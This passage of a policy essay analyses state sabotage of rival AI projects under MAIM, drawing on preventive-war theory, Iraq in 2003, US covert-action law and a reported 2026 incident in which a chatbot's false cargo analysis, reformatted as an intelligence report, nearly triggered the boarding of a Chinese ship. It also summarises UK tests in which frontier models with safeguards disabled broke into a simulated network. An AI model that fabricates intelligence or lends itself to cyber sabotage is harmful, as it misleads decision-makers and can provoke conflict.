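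If the government sabotaged every project with more than a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous, it would sabotage even the projects that its intelligence service had not flagged. In the example, 5 of those 860 projects are dangerous, which is about 0.6 percent, or twice the threshold. The government would act against all 1,000 projects, so the service's flags would not change any decision.

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to treat even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty when choosing its response. Such a rule may make sense for minor precautions, such as watching the scientists more closely. It is much harder to defend for an attack, because at those odds 99 out of 100 attacks would target people who were not giving such help.

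The usual error is to increase H while leaving K and F unchanged. Sabotage between nuclear powers carries some chance of nuclear war, and an official who counts a small chance of extinction on one side of the sum has to count the chance of nuclear war on the other. If H, K and F all become a thousand times larger, the threshold stays the same. A supporter of sabotage can still argue that losing control of superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, or that a quiet cyberattack is very unlikely to start one. Both claims may be true, but they need evidence, and they still give a threshold above zero.

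The second government, whose costs are 3, could also ask for an independent check before acting. On average the check is worth having, because it would clear about 64 percent of flagged projects and the government would avoid attacking them. But acting at once would be better if the delay carried more than about a one-in-six chance of losing the opportunity. A government facing a fast-moving project therefore has more reason to skip the check that would catch a mistake. Arnold describes a fearful government in this position, which reasons that retaliation may harm it less than permanent domination by its rival. It may also expect the rival to be making the same calculation about the government's projects, which is another reason to act first.

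### When a rival can hide what it is doing

Rivals choose what to build partly by guessing whether anyone will notice. The calculations so far leave this out, because they treat the rival's project as a fixed fact that the government is trying to discover. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a model of preventive war built around this problem, in which a state decides whether to invest in new military power and an adversary that would lose from the shift decides whether to attack first.

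If an adversary can see every investment a state makes, its threat to attack keeps the peace, because the state knows it can't hide a large build-up and doesn't start one. If investments can go unnoticed, the state is tempted to finish in secret and present its new power as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

The threshold formula gives a simplified version of the result. Suppose the adversary has looked for a secret program and found nothing. If it always attacked anyway, the state would gain little by paying for one. But if the state never had a program, attacking would be a waste, and once the adversary stopped attacking, a secret program would become attractive again. Neither side can settle on a fixed policy, so both act unpredictably. In equilibrium, the adversary is indifferent between attacking and waiting,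 which happens when the chance of a hidden program equals the adversary's threshold.

With a threshold of 0.46, then, 54 percent of the attacks it makes without evidence hit a state that has no program, and with a threshold of 0.11, 89 percent do. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. This complicates the case for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better and less costly ways to disable AI projects. Better sabotage tools strengthen deterrence when states can see what their rivals are doing, but lead to more attacks on harmless projects when they can't.

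The model doesn't fit AI perfectly. In the model, a state decides to arm, and a threat can influence that decision. But a company might drift into autonomous research without anyone in its country's government having decided anything, and then a threat would have less influence.

Another line of theory is more hopeful. Much of the work on preventive war assumes that states know in advance how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on sudden changes in the balance of power, drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Shifts in power can still cause war in this model, but less often than earlier models predicted. A government that keeps updating its estimates has less reason to panic over a single jump in a rival's capabilities. For instance, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with the American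 laboratories in the summer of 2026, anyone who gave proper weight to the previous three years would have expected the American lead to reappear, as it did within weeks.

How much this helps depends on whether the past is a good guide. People fear an intelligence recursion because they expect progress to break with the previous trend. To them, an official who averages over three years of steady American leads is making the mistake that lets a rival win. Uncertainty is likely to frighten governments that expect a sudden break, though it calms those that expect the trend to roughly continue.

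### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq, the best-documented modern case of a government going to war over a weapons program that did not exist.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau didn't accept the nuclear judgment, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council and claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Several American documents repeated this claim, but it came mainly from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. He later admitted making the story up.

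By then inspectors were back in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council had unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The inspectors had since made hundreds of visits. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy under their supervision. They also complained that Iraq was cooperating slowly and grudgingly. But on March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and told the Council that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no mobile weapons laboratories and said the remaining work would take months.

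American officials often took the lack of discoveries as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. They could have been right, but finding nothing is uninformative only if inspectors would have been just as likely to find nothing whether or not Iraq had weapons. Suppose an official began 80 percent sure that Iraq had an active program, and thought inspectors would have had an 80 percent chance of finding it by March if it existed. Finding nothing should have lowered the official's confidence to 44 percent. With the thresholds from earlier, that would be just enough to stop the government whose costs are 15, but not nearly enough to stop the one whose costs are 3.

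The intelligence on Iraq was bad, which is the familiar explanation for the invasion. But a government with a low enough threshold for acting would have invaded on good intelligence too, and sending more inspectors would not have changed its mind.

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution explicitly backing the use of force. They couldn't get the nine votes they needed, and France said it would veto the text. They gave up on March 17, and the invasion began three days later. Washington and London maintained that earlier resolutions already authorized it.

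After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons for more than a year. In its main report, in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from some old and abandoned munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume the work once sanctions ended, and had been content for Iran to think Iraq was still armed. A state without the weapons therefore had reasons to look as if it might have them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraqi weapons.

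The estimates on the other side of the formula were also wrong. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and, by most counts, well over 100,000 Iraqis, and it lasted far longer than its planners expected. Had they foreseen this, their threshold would have been higher. Histories of the war focus mostly on errors about p, but K and F are also forecasts, and a government eager to act has a strong incentive to keep them low.

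In at least one respect, Iraq was also an easier case than an AI project would be. The investigators knew what a chemical shell or a centrifuge looks like, and once the United States occupied the country they could search wherever they wanted. A state that sabotages a Chinese or American laboratory will not be able to search it afterwards.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

A more recent mistake involved China directly and began with an AI system. CNN disclosed it on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

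*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, so it looked to colleagues like any other.

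Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. According to a CNN passage in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the analyst's report only just before the operation, when they discovered how it had been produced and found the error. One of CNN's sources called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

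The account comes from four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and neither CNN nor the Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), identified what the ship was carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but nobody outside the government has seen it. The sources do agree on the main events, and officials did call off the operation.

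The low base rate should have made everyone suspicious of the warning. Suppose that one Chinese ship in a thousand in those waters carried parts for nuclear weapons, which is probably a large overestimate. If the warning was as reliable as the one in the earlier example, it would catch 90 percent of the ships carrying parts and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. The chance that a flagged ship carried parts would then be less than 1 percent. A chatbot's reading of a manifest may well have been less reliable than that. Running the result through AI a second time added no evidence, and it removed the signs of how weak the evidence was.

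In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, read the answer and passed it on, but was no more of an independent check than an agency that repeats what another agency's informant said. Somebody prevented the boarding by asking where the claim had come from.

Governments will be tempted to use AI in the same way to judge rival AI projects, since they must sort through huge amounts of satellite imagery, shipping records and intercepted messages. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI can help states verify what their rivals are doing, though Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet. Schuler notes CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems'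 output.

A false report about an AI project could also be harder to catch. A boarding party would have known within hours what the ship was carrying, though boarding it might have started a fight with China. If an analyst wrote that a laboratory in Hangzhou was three months from an intelligence recursion, there would be no physical cargo to check the claim against.

Four days after CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the senators also cited an American strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They wanted strong standards to keep AI errors out of finished intelligence, particularly intelligence that might prompt an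 attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". They also asked the investigators to look for any other serious failures that had not been made public. The public learned of the Chinese ship only because people who knew about it talked to reporters, months after the aircraft had turned back.

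## Why the strongest state has the most discretion

American forces could plan to board a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's mistake because they already had aircraft and armed personnel in the Middle East. Given the same false report, a government without such forces there could only have complained.

The same holds for AI projects. In theory, MAIM puts every state under the same threat, and any government may decide that a foreign project is too dangerous to leave alone. But to act on that judgement, and to get away with being wrong, a government has to see into the project, disrupt it, protect its own projects from retaliatory sabotage, and withstand any other retaliation. States differ greatly in these abilities. A state with all four can act on its own judgement without asking anyone's permission or fearing much punishment.

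### What a frontier lead adds

A frontier lead, the advantage of the state whose developers have the most capable AI, probably helps least with monitoring rivals' projects. It helps somewhat, because the leader's engineers know what their own last steps toward automated research looked like, and its analysts can compare a rival's chip purchases and hiring with those steps. But Arnold argues that China may still see more of American projects than the United States sees of Chinese ones. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following the technical work. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can scale to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent reports from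 San Francisco and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

A lead matters much more for disrupting a project, at least by cyberattack, because AI can now do much of the work. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results of the British institute's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The main figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

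| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute spent five months building the network with a security firm and, unlike in its earlier tests, planted no weakness for the models to find. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. But the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A laboratory that expected an attack would be a harder target.

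The most important result for the balance between states is that the older model always failed and the newer ones always succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. If capability arrives in jumps like this, a lead of four to nine months, which looks modest on a general index, can be the difference between an attack that never works and one that always does. A rival nine months behind would have the same capability before the end of 2027, so a leader inclined to use its advantage has reason to use it soon.

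The leading state's government is also well placed to get its companies' models without the safeguards in the public versions, though the British tests show that an ally can get them too if the developer agrees. An AI lead helps less with physical attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

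Protecting one's own projects is expensive because the defender has to spend in advance and cover every weak point, while the attacker needs only one. Karl Mueller makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because it is large and diverse. A lead in cyber capability adds to this protection, because the leader can search its own networks for flaws before a rival has a model good enough to find them. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon notes that a leap in cyberattack should also bring a leap in cyberdefense, so the net effect is unclear once both sides have it. Until then, the leader has an advantage in both attack and defense.

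MAIM needs both sides to remain vulnerable to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller points out that most resilience measures give a state little new power to attack. But if the United States could already sabotage Chinese laboratories, protecting its own would take away China's ability to reply in kind, and the threat of sabotage would then deter only China.

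*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts by modeling the American-Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The result is mutual sabotage. But if one player protects itself so that the other's sabotage no longer works, the same incentives produce sabotage by one side only.

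A lead in frontier AI can both help and hurt a state facing retaliation. The United States has a large economy and a military that could punish most attackers, so it can act on weaker evidence than a more exposed state could. But it also has more to lose if its AI industry is attacked. Mueller warns that a state losing the race might be glad to exchange damage with the leader, trading "its rook for an opponent's queen". A leader that sabotages a rival's laboratory and loses one of its own in return may come out worse, and it risks far greater losses if the rival has nuclear weapons.

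### A promise the leader can't make

A leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use a later advantage against them, but such promises are hard to trust. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational governments fight when war destroys things both sides value and some settlement should leave both better off. One answer is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to war but at least one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

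Suppose that everything two states dispute is worth 100. The state that is behind in AI would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance once its rival has superintelligence. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won.

If the trailing state fights now, it can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If it waits, the leader will be able to expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war and will have no reason to accept less. That leaves at most 20 for the trailing state, so it does better by fighting now.

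Yet the war is a waste. A lasting 60–40 split would give the leader 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from war today, and would give its rival 40 instead of 30. The leader would happily promise such a split. But once it had superintelligence it could get 80 by breaking the promise, and its rival knows this. More generally, the state that is falling behind gains by fighting when

fall in its chance of winning > its cost of war + the leader's cost of war

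with the costs measured as shares of what is in dispute. In the example, 0.3 is greater than 0.2. The leader could also buy peace by handing something over now, while its rival can still fight, but this works only if it can offer enough to make up for the later loss.

Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism also explains pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. An AI project that might produce superintelligence would affect future bargaining power more than almost anything else. It would be hard to compromise over, because each concession would weaken the conceding state in the next negotiation.

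Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it had overwhelming superiority, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. One possible solution is to write the promise into the AI's specification, which would forbid the system to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much. China would also need to confirm that the rule was really in the system and that nobody could train it out, which would require more access to an American laboratory than any foreign government has ever had.

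The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes from Fearon's argument that there is a significant risk of war before one state gets superintelligence. In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios in which AI competition might lead to war. They found the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state was relatively more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks".

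The comparison fits the commitment problem. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast, whereas a state that already has the monopoly knows the technology works and can expect its advantage to shrink as others catch up. The monopolist therefore has the strongest reason to attack just when it is most able to. MAIM assumes that weaker states will restrain whichever state is about to win. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger is that the winner will then stop every other state from catching up.

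The low estimate is only somewhat reassuring, because it concerns war. A covert cyberattack that delayed a rival's training run by a few months would count as sabotage under MAIM without starting a war, and governments have used such attacks far more freely than bombs.

The estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the RAND research in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He argued that experts may make war more likely if they convince politicians that AI will transform the balance of power, but that the alternative is to keep politicians uninformed. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. Washington has limited control over such claims while American AI companies are courting investors.

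### Which nuclear programs states attacked

Nuclear programs offer the best evidence on how governments have used the power to stop a rival's technology. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey that draws on this work, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on facilities in states without nuclear weapons. The main cases up to 2000 are these:

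| Location of the facilities | States that attacked | States that seriously considered it |
|---|---|---|
| German-occupied Norway | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991 and 1993; United States and Britain, 1998 | |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | |
| China | | United States, early 1960s |
| Israel | | Egypt, 1967 |
| South Africa | | Soviet Union, 1970s |
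| Pakistan | | India, 1980s |
| India | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| North Korea | | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had previously fought the target and when the target was highly authoritarian. In Fuhrmann and Kreps' statistical model, the coefficient for a history of violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three standard errors above zero, so the link is unlikely to be a fluke, and another team reproduced the figure using the original data and code. However, the coefficient doesn't mean that past fighting made an attack 2.8 times as likely.

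The results suggest that strength alone does not decide who attacks. Fuhrmann notes that many of the factors connected with an attacker's chances of success and what it stood to lose were statistically insignificant. In an earlier draft, Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no evidence that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. Governments that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious losses.

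But the analysis groups attacks with plans that governments dropped, and strength seems to matter most in turning a plan into an attack. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa and gave up when Washington did not respond positively. India called off a raid on Pakistan at the last minute, and one reason it held back in those years was fear of condemnation. Zambia may have had as much reason to fear a South African bomb as anyone, but it could not have destroyed the facilities alone. Outside full-scale wars, the attackers up to 2000 were Israel, the United States and Britain, all far stronger in the air than their target, Iraq. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

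With so few attacks, a statistical test could easily miss such an effect. The list of plans is also incomplete, because historians know about them only where archives have opened or officials have talked.

All the attacks on states without nuclear weapons targeted non-democracies, although several democracies built bombs or considered it. American officials in the early 1950s would never have bombed British nuclear facilities, which could have produced the same weapon. If governments judge AI projects the same way, a Chinese laboratory will alarm Washington at a level of capability Washington would accept in a British one. Beijing will be similarly quick to suspect American laboratories, but the stronger state can act on its suspicion more often.

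The record is very different for states that already had nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese facilities in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed far from it. The United States, China and Russia are all nuclear powers, so the history of attacks on Iraq may be a poor guide to how they would treat one another.

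### Why a weaker state might still act

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that a lead in frontier AI would let the United States act as it likes against China. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI won't remove this constraint. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation of thousands of steps that it could never rehearse under real conditions. Even a small chance of failure would be intolerable. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

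Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. A Chinese government that believed its survival was at stake might well outbid an American one that wanted to stay ahead in AI.

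If Fearon is right that superintelligence wouldn't put a nuclear power at anyone's mercy, the leader has less freedom to attack and its rivals have less reason to sabotage it. But nuclear threats are hard to believe when the provocation is small. Mueller points out that some attacks must be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Covert sabotage would probably fall below it, whether the saboteur was American or Chinese.

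China and Russia have shown that they can get into foreign networks without the best AI. In 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. NotPetya, malicious software that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world. Many of those companies were probably not intended targets, so the attack is better evidence of an ability to do damage than of an ability to control who is harmed.

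Delaney makes the most explicit estimate of what a weaker state would do. The analysis treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks MAIM's prediction into three steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
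| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of six months, so on these figures the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. That leaves a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively but the United States does not give way, the path most likely to lead to a major war.

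These credences are one researcher's judgements, and small changes in them compound. The final figure would be 39 percent if each were ten points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. The steps also affect one another. Delaney notes that China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The 60 percent estimate for a Chinese attack rests on fairly evenly matched arguments. Governments will take large risks to protect their sovereignty, and China could begin with cyberattacks and stop if they worked. On the other side, China may fear retaliation, find no clear moment to act, or expect to catch up anyway. Mueller also thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason to resort to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete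 in AI.

A frontier lead therefore doesn't let the United States alone decide which projects are dangerous. Delaney's figures imply a substantial chance that China will also act on its own judgment. But China would be attacking a stronger state that might retaliate on a larger scale, and Delaney's 60 percent already accounts for that fear. The United States would face a similar danger if it sabotaged China, but much less if it sabotaged a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a close nuclear-armed ally.

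### Chinese objections to American gatekeeping

The Chinese government objected to American control over other countries' technology before anyone proposed MAIM. In February 2023, its foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accuses the United States of using monopoly power and restrictions on high-tech exports to hold back other countries' scientific and economic development. Its examples include the campaign against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the controls on semiconductors.

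Beijing's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from October of the same year, applies the objection to AI. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. It also calls for discussion of an international AI governance body within the United Nations.

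These texts concern trade restrictions and don't discuss sabotage. They also serve the interests of a government that wants American chips. An equal right to develop AI would be hard to reconcile with any Chinese attack on an American laboratory. But if Beijing considers it coercion when Washington refuses to sell a chip, it is unlikely to accept Washington's right to disable the data center where the chip would have gone. Because Beijing rejects Washington's authority to decide who may develop AI, better evidence about a particular project would not be enough to win its consent.

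The principle of equal rights may appeal even more to countries weaker than China, which can answer American sabotage with its own hackers and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons. A country that hosts a large data center but has neither these means nor an ally willing to use them for it would have to rely on the stronger state to judge the project fairly.

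## Which officials inside a government would decide

No real government decides as a single player, although game theorists, including Root, usually model governments that way. A handful of officials would judge how dangerous a foreign AI project is, relying on whatever evidence their staff gave them.

### What American law requires

American officials who wanted to sabotage an AI project secretly could use the CIA or the military, which would operate under different rules. The CIA would normally do it as covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* defines this as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Secretly ruining a foreign training run would fit that definition.

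Only the president can approve covert action. The law requires a "finding", a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of each party on the two committees. A president who tells nobody beforehand must inform the committees afterwards and explain the delay. None of these members can veto the action, but Congress can cut off its funding.

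Congress excluded "traditional military activities" from the definition of covert action, and in 2018 it classified clandestine military cyber operations as such activities. Under section 394 of the federal statutes on the military (govinfo, *Title 10—Armed Forces*), either the president or the secretary of defense can authorize such an operation, even against a country the United States is not fighting. Its permitted purposes include deterring hostilities and "preparation of the environment", which in practice means getting into an opponent's networks before any conflict.

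Congress set a stricter test than section 394 in a 2022 provision, which lets the president authorize cyber operations in response to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks in cyberspace" by a foreign power. That wouldn't cover a laboratory that is only training a model. Section 394 doesn't require an ongoing attack. The military has to be defending the United States or its allies, but an official who already considered a foreign project dangerous would see sabotage as defense.

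Section 394 applies to operations that are "appropriately authorized", and presidents have disagreed about how much to delegate. A directive that Barack Obama signed in 2012 required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with a classified order, NSPM-13, that allowed the secretary of defense to approve some time-sensitive operations under authority delegated in advance. An intelligence recursion that seemed to be weeks from superintelligence would be a highly time-sensitive target.

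Section 395, also on govinfo, covers what the military must tell Congress. The three routes compare as follows:

| Type of operation | Who approves it | Which committees learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | President | Intelligence | Normally before it starts |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | President or secretary of defense | Armed services and appropriations | Within 48 hours afterwards |
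| Other clandestine military cyber operation | President or secretary of defense | Armed services and appropriations | At the next quarterly briefing |

Outside open hostilities, a cyber operation against another country counts as sensitive if officials see a medium or high risk of, for example, collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The estimate of retaliation comes from the operation's own plan, so the planners have some influence over how soon Congress hears about it. They could hardly rate that risk as low for an attack on a leading Chinese laboratory, but even with a higher rating, the committees might not learn of the attack until two days after it happened.

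None of these rules requires a court, an independent scientist or another government to agree that the project is dangerous, although a president could order an independent check.

### The October 2026 task force and the AI companies

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to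 protect the interests of Americans.

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that assess foreign AI projects and is the president's principal adviser on their findings, though the purposes Trump announced include neither judging such projects nor sabotaging them. Clayton's two jobs could conflict. As intelligence director, Clayton should tell the president if a Chinese laboratory is less advanced than people fear. As head of the task force, Clayton is responsible for keeping the United States ahead, and an alarming report would help justify more money and fewer restrictions for American AI. Governments usually try to keep intelligence analysts at some distance from policy for this reason, and the case for invading Iraq showed the danger of not doing so.

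AI companies will probably have some influence on the task force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the announcement came the week after Trump met the heads of the largest companies. Trump told reporters that they had signed a voluntary accord, which Fortune described as in effect letting the industry police itself. The task force will also consult AI companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

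Any government judging a foreign project would want help from AI companies, because their engineers know better than almost any official what to look for in a rival laboratory. But the companies would gain customers, investors and time if that rival stopped. Even an executive who sincerely believes that a competitor is dangerous is biased by these incentives, and officials without technical knowledge will find it hard to correct for that bias.

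Some of the companies' interests weigh against sabotage, because China would probably retaliate against their data centers, and a chip maker that supplied the Chinese laboratory would lose a customer. Officials could get some of the same expertise from people with no models to sell, including METR and the government's own testers at CAISI. They could ask the companies narrow factual questions, such as how much computing power a certain kind of training run needs, without asking them whether to attack.

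### Who would decide in China

Outsiders know much less about how China's leaders would make this decision. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The military created a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024 and placed it directly under the commission. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, also runs hacking operations, some through private contractors.

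Xi would have the final say on attacking an American laboratory if the question reached him. It is less clear whether a lower official could approve an attack without asking him, or whether anyone would have to review the evidence first. American investigators who found malicious code in a San Francisco laboratory might work out which agency had put it there and still not know whether Xi had ordered it.

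Purges have also left fewer people in a position to disagree with Xi. The commission had seven members in 2022, but by early 2026 only Xi and one general remained in good standing. An officer who doubted a report about an American AI project might well keep quiet.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The best record of officials discussing this kind of decision comes from Washington in the early 1960s, when two presidents considered attacking China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the discussions from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

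One adviser recalled that John F. Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. Nobody in the government had yet prepared a comprehensive analysis of what China would do with the bomb.

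Intelligence analysts knew that China had a nuclear program but misunderstood how it worked. They assumed the first bomb would use plutonium. When a spy plane photographed a plant at Baotou in March 1963, they mistook it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. They also thought an enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make bomb-grade uranium. Lanzhou was actually only months away from producing enough for a weapon.

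In August 1964, satellite pictures showed a tower at a test site in western China. CIA analysts still predicted that China wouldn't test before 1965, because they didn't think it had enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, and two outside nuclear advisers challenged the analysts' reasoning. On October 15, CIA scientists acknowledged that a test could come at any time, but expected it within six to eight months. China exploded a uranium bomb the next day.

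While the analysts were looking for plutonium, other officials considered how to stop the program:

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1963 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff list options ranging from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear strike | Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, calls overt force "unrealistic" |
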